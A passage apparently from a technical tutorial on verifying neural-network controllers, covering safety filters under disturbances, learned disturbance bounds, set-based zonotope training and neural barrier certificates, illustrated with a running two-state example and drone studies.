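Recovery is not always possible. From (2, 1), which lies in the safe region but outside Ω, no action within the actuator's limits passes the test, so the optimisation problem has no solution. The designer has to decide in advance what the system does in this case. It can brake, switch to a backup controller or apply the action that violates the constraints least. None of these carries a guarantee unless a separate proof covers the larger disturbance.

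Selim and colleagues tested a six-rotor drone in simulated wind. Their filter prevented all collisions, but they had recorded its data in wind. With two other filters, which had prevented all collisions in the three tasks without wind, the drone collided in 2 and 7 per cent of cases. Selim and colleagues also note that their method doesn't handle sudden changes in the noise. A system could detect such a change by subtracting the model's prediction from each measured state, but only after the disturbance has acted.

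If the system detects a disturbance outside W, it can enlarge W, but it must then check again that Ω is invariant. In the example, Ω remains invariant under u = −z for disturbances of up to 0.5 in each variable, which leaves a large margin over the assumed bound. The designer can therefore assume a larger bound from the start, but the system will then reject more actions.

The disturbance can exceed a bound learned during operation. Hadjiloizou and colleagues set the bound at the predicted mean plus or minus three standard deviations. Even if the disturbance is normally distributed and the prediction is perfect, about 0.27 per cent of values lie outside this range. At the drone's 50 steps per second, each component of the disturbance would violate the bound once every 7.4 seconds on average. Hadjiloizou and colleagues also state that their framework does not cover someone abruptly pushing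 the drone.

A similar limit applies to visuomotor policies, which choose actions from camera images. No simple bounded set describes every image that a camera might produce in a given state, so designers usually have to estimate the error in the perceived state from recorded examples. If 999 errors have been recorded, and every order of these and the next error is equally likely, the next error has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding the largest recorded one. A safety claim based on this bound is probabilistic, weakens over many steps, and no longer holds if the lighting or the surroundings change.

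### Training a network that is easier to verify

A filter needs computing time at every step for as long as the system runs. Set-based training instead aims for a network that passes verification without a filter. Ordinary training passes single states through the network. Set-based training passes small zonotopes through it and adds the size of the output zonotope to the loss. A typical loss is

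(1 − τ) · (error at the centre) + τ · (size of the output zonotope),

where τ is between 0 and 1. The size can be the sum of the absolute values of all generator entries. The slopes and error terms of the ReLU relaxation depend on the network's weights, so training can compute derivatives through the whole enclosure.

The running example shows why this can help. The networks u = −ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) and u = 3 − ReLU(z + 3) both return −z everywhere in the safe region, where z lies between −3 and 3, so ordinary training does not favor either one. On the initial box, the enclosure of u has half-width 2.25 for the first network and 1.5 for the second. The input to the second network's only neuron is never negative, so the neuron needs no relaxation. The computed reachable sets are therefore exact for the second network, and the re-entry proof that failed for the first network succeeds.

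If τ is too large, training favours a controller that hardly reacts to the state. The constant output u = 0 has size zero, but without control the system can move from (1, 1) to x1 = 2.1 in one step. Penalising the size of the next state set avoids this. Its half-widths in x1 and x2 add up to 3.2 for u = 0, 3.075 for the first network and 1.95 for the second.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues apply set-based training to neural barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is at most zero on the initial set and positive on every unsafe state. Whenever B is at most zero, it must also be at most zero at the next step, whatever the disturbance. The states with B ≤ 0 then form a robust invariant set. A neural network can represent invariant sets with more complicated shapes than a zonotope.

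For the example with the exact law, B(x) = max(|x1|, |x2|, |x1 + x2|) − 2 is a barrier certificate, and Ω is the set of states where B ≤ 0. After one step from anywhere in Ω, B is at most −0.4. A small ReLU network can compute B exactly. If B is learned, the proof has to bound it over whole sets. Training on sets tightens these bounds, but a verifier still has to check the finished certificate.
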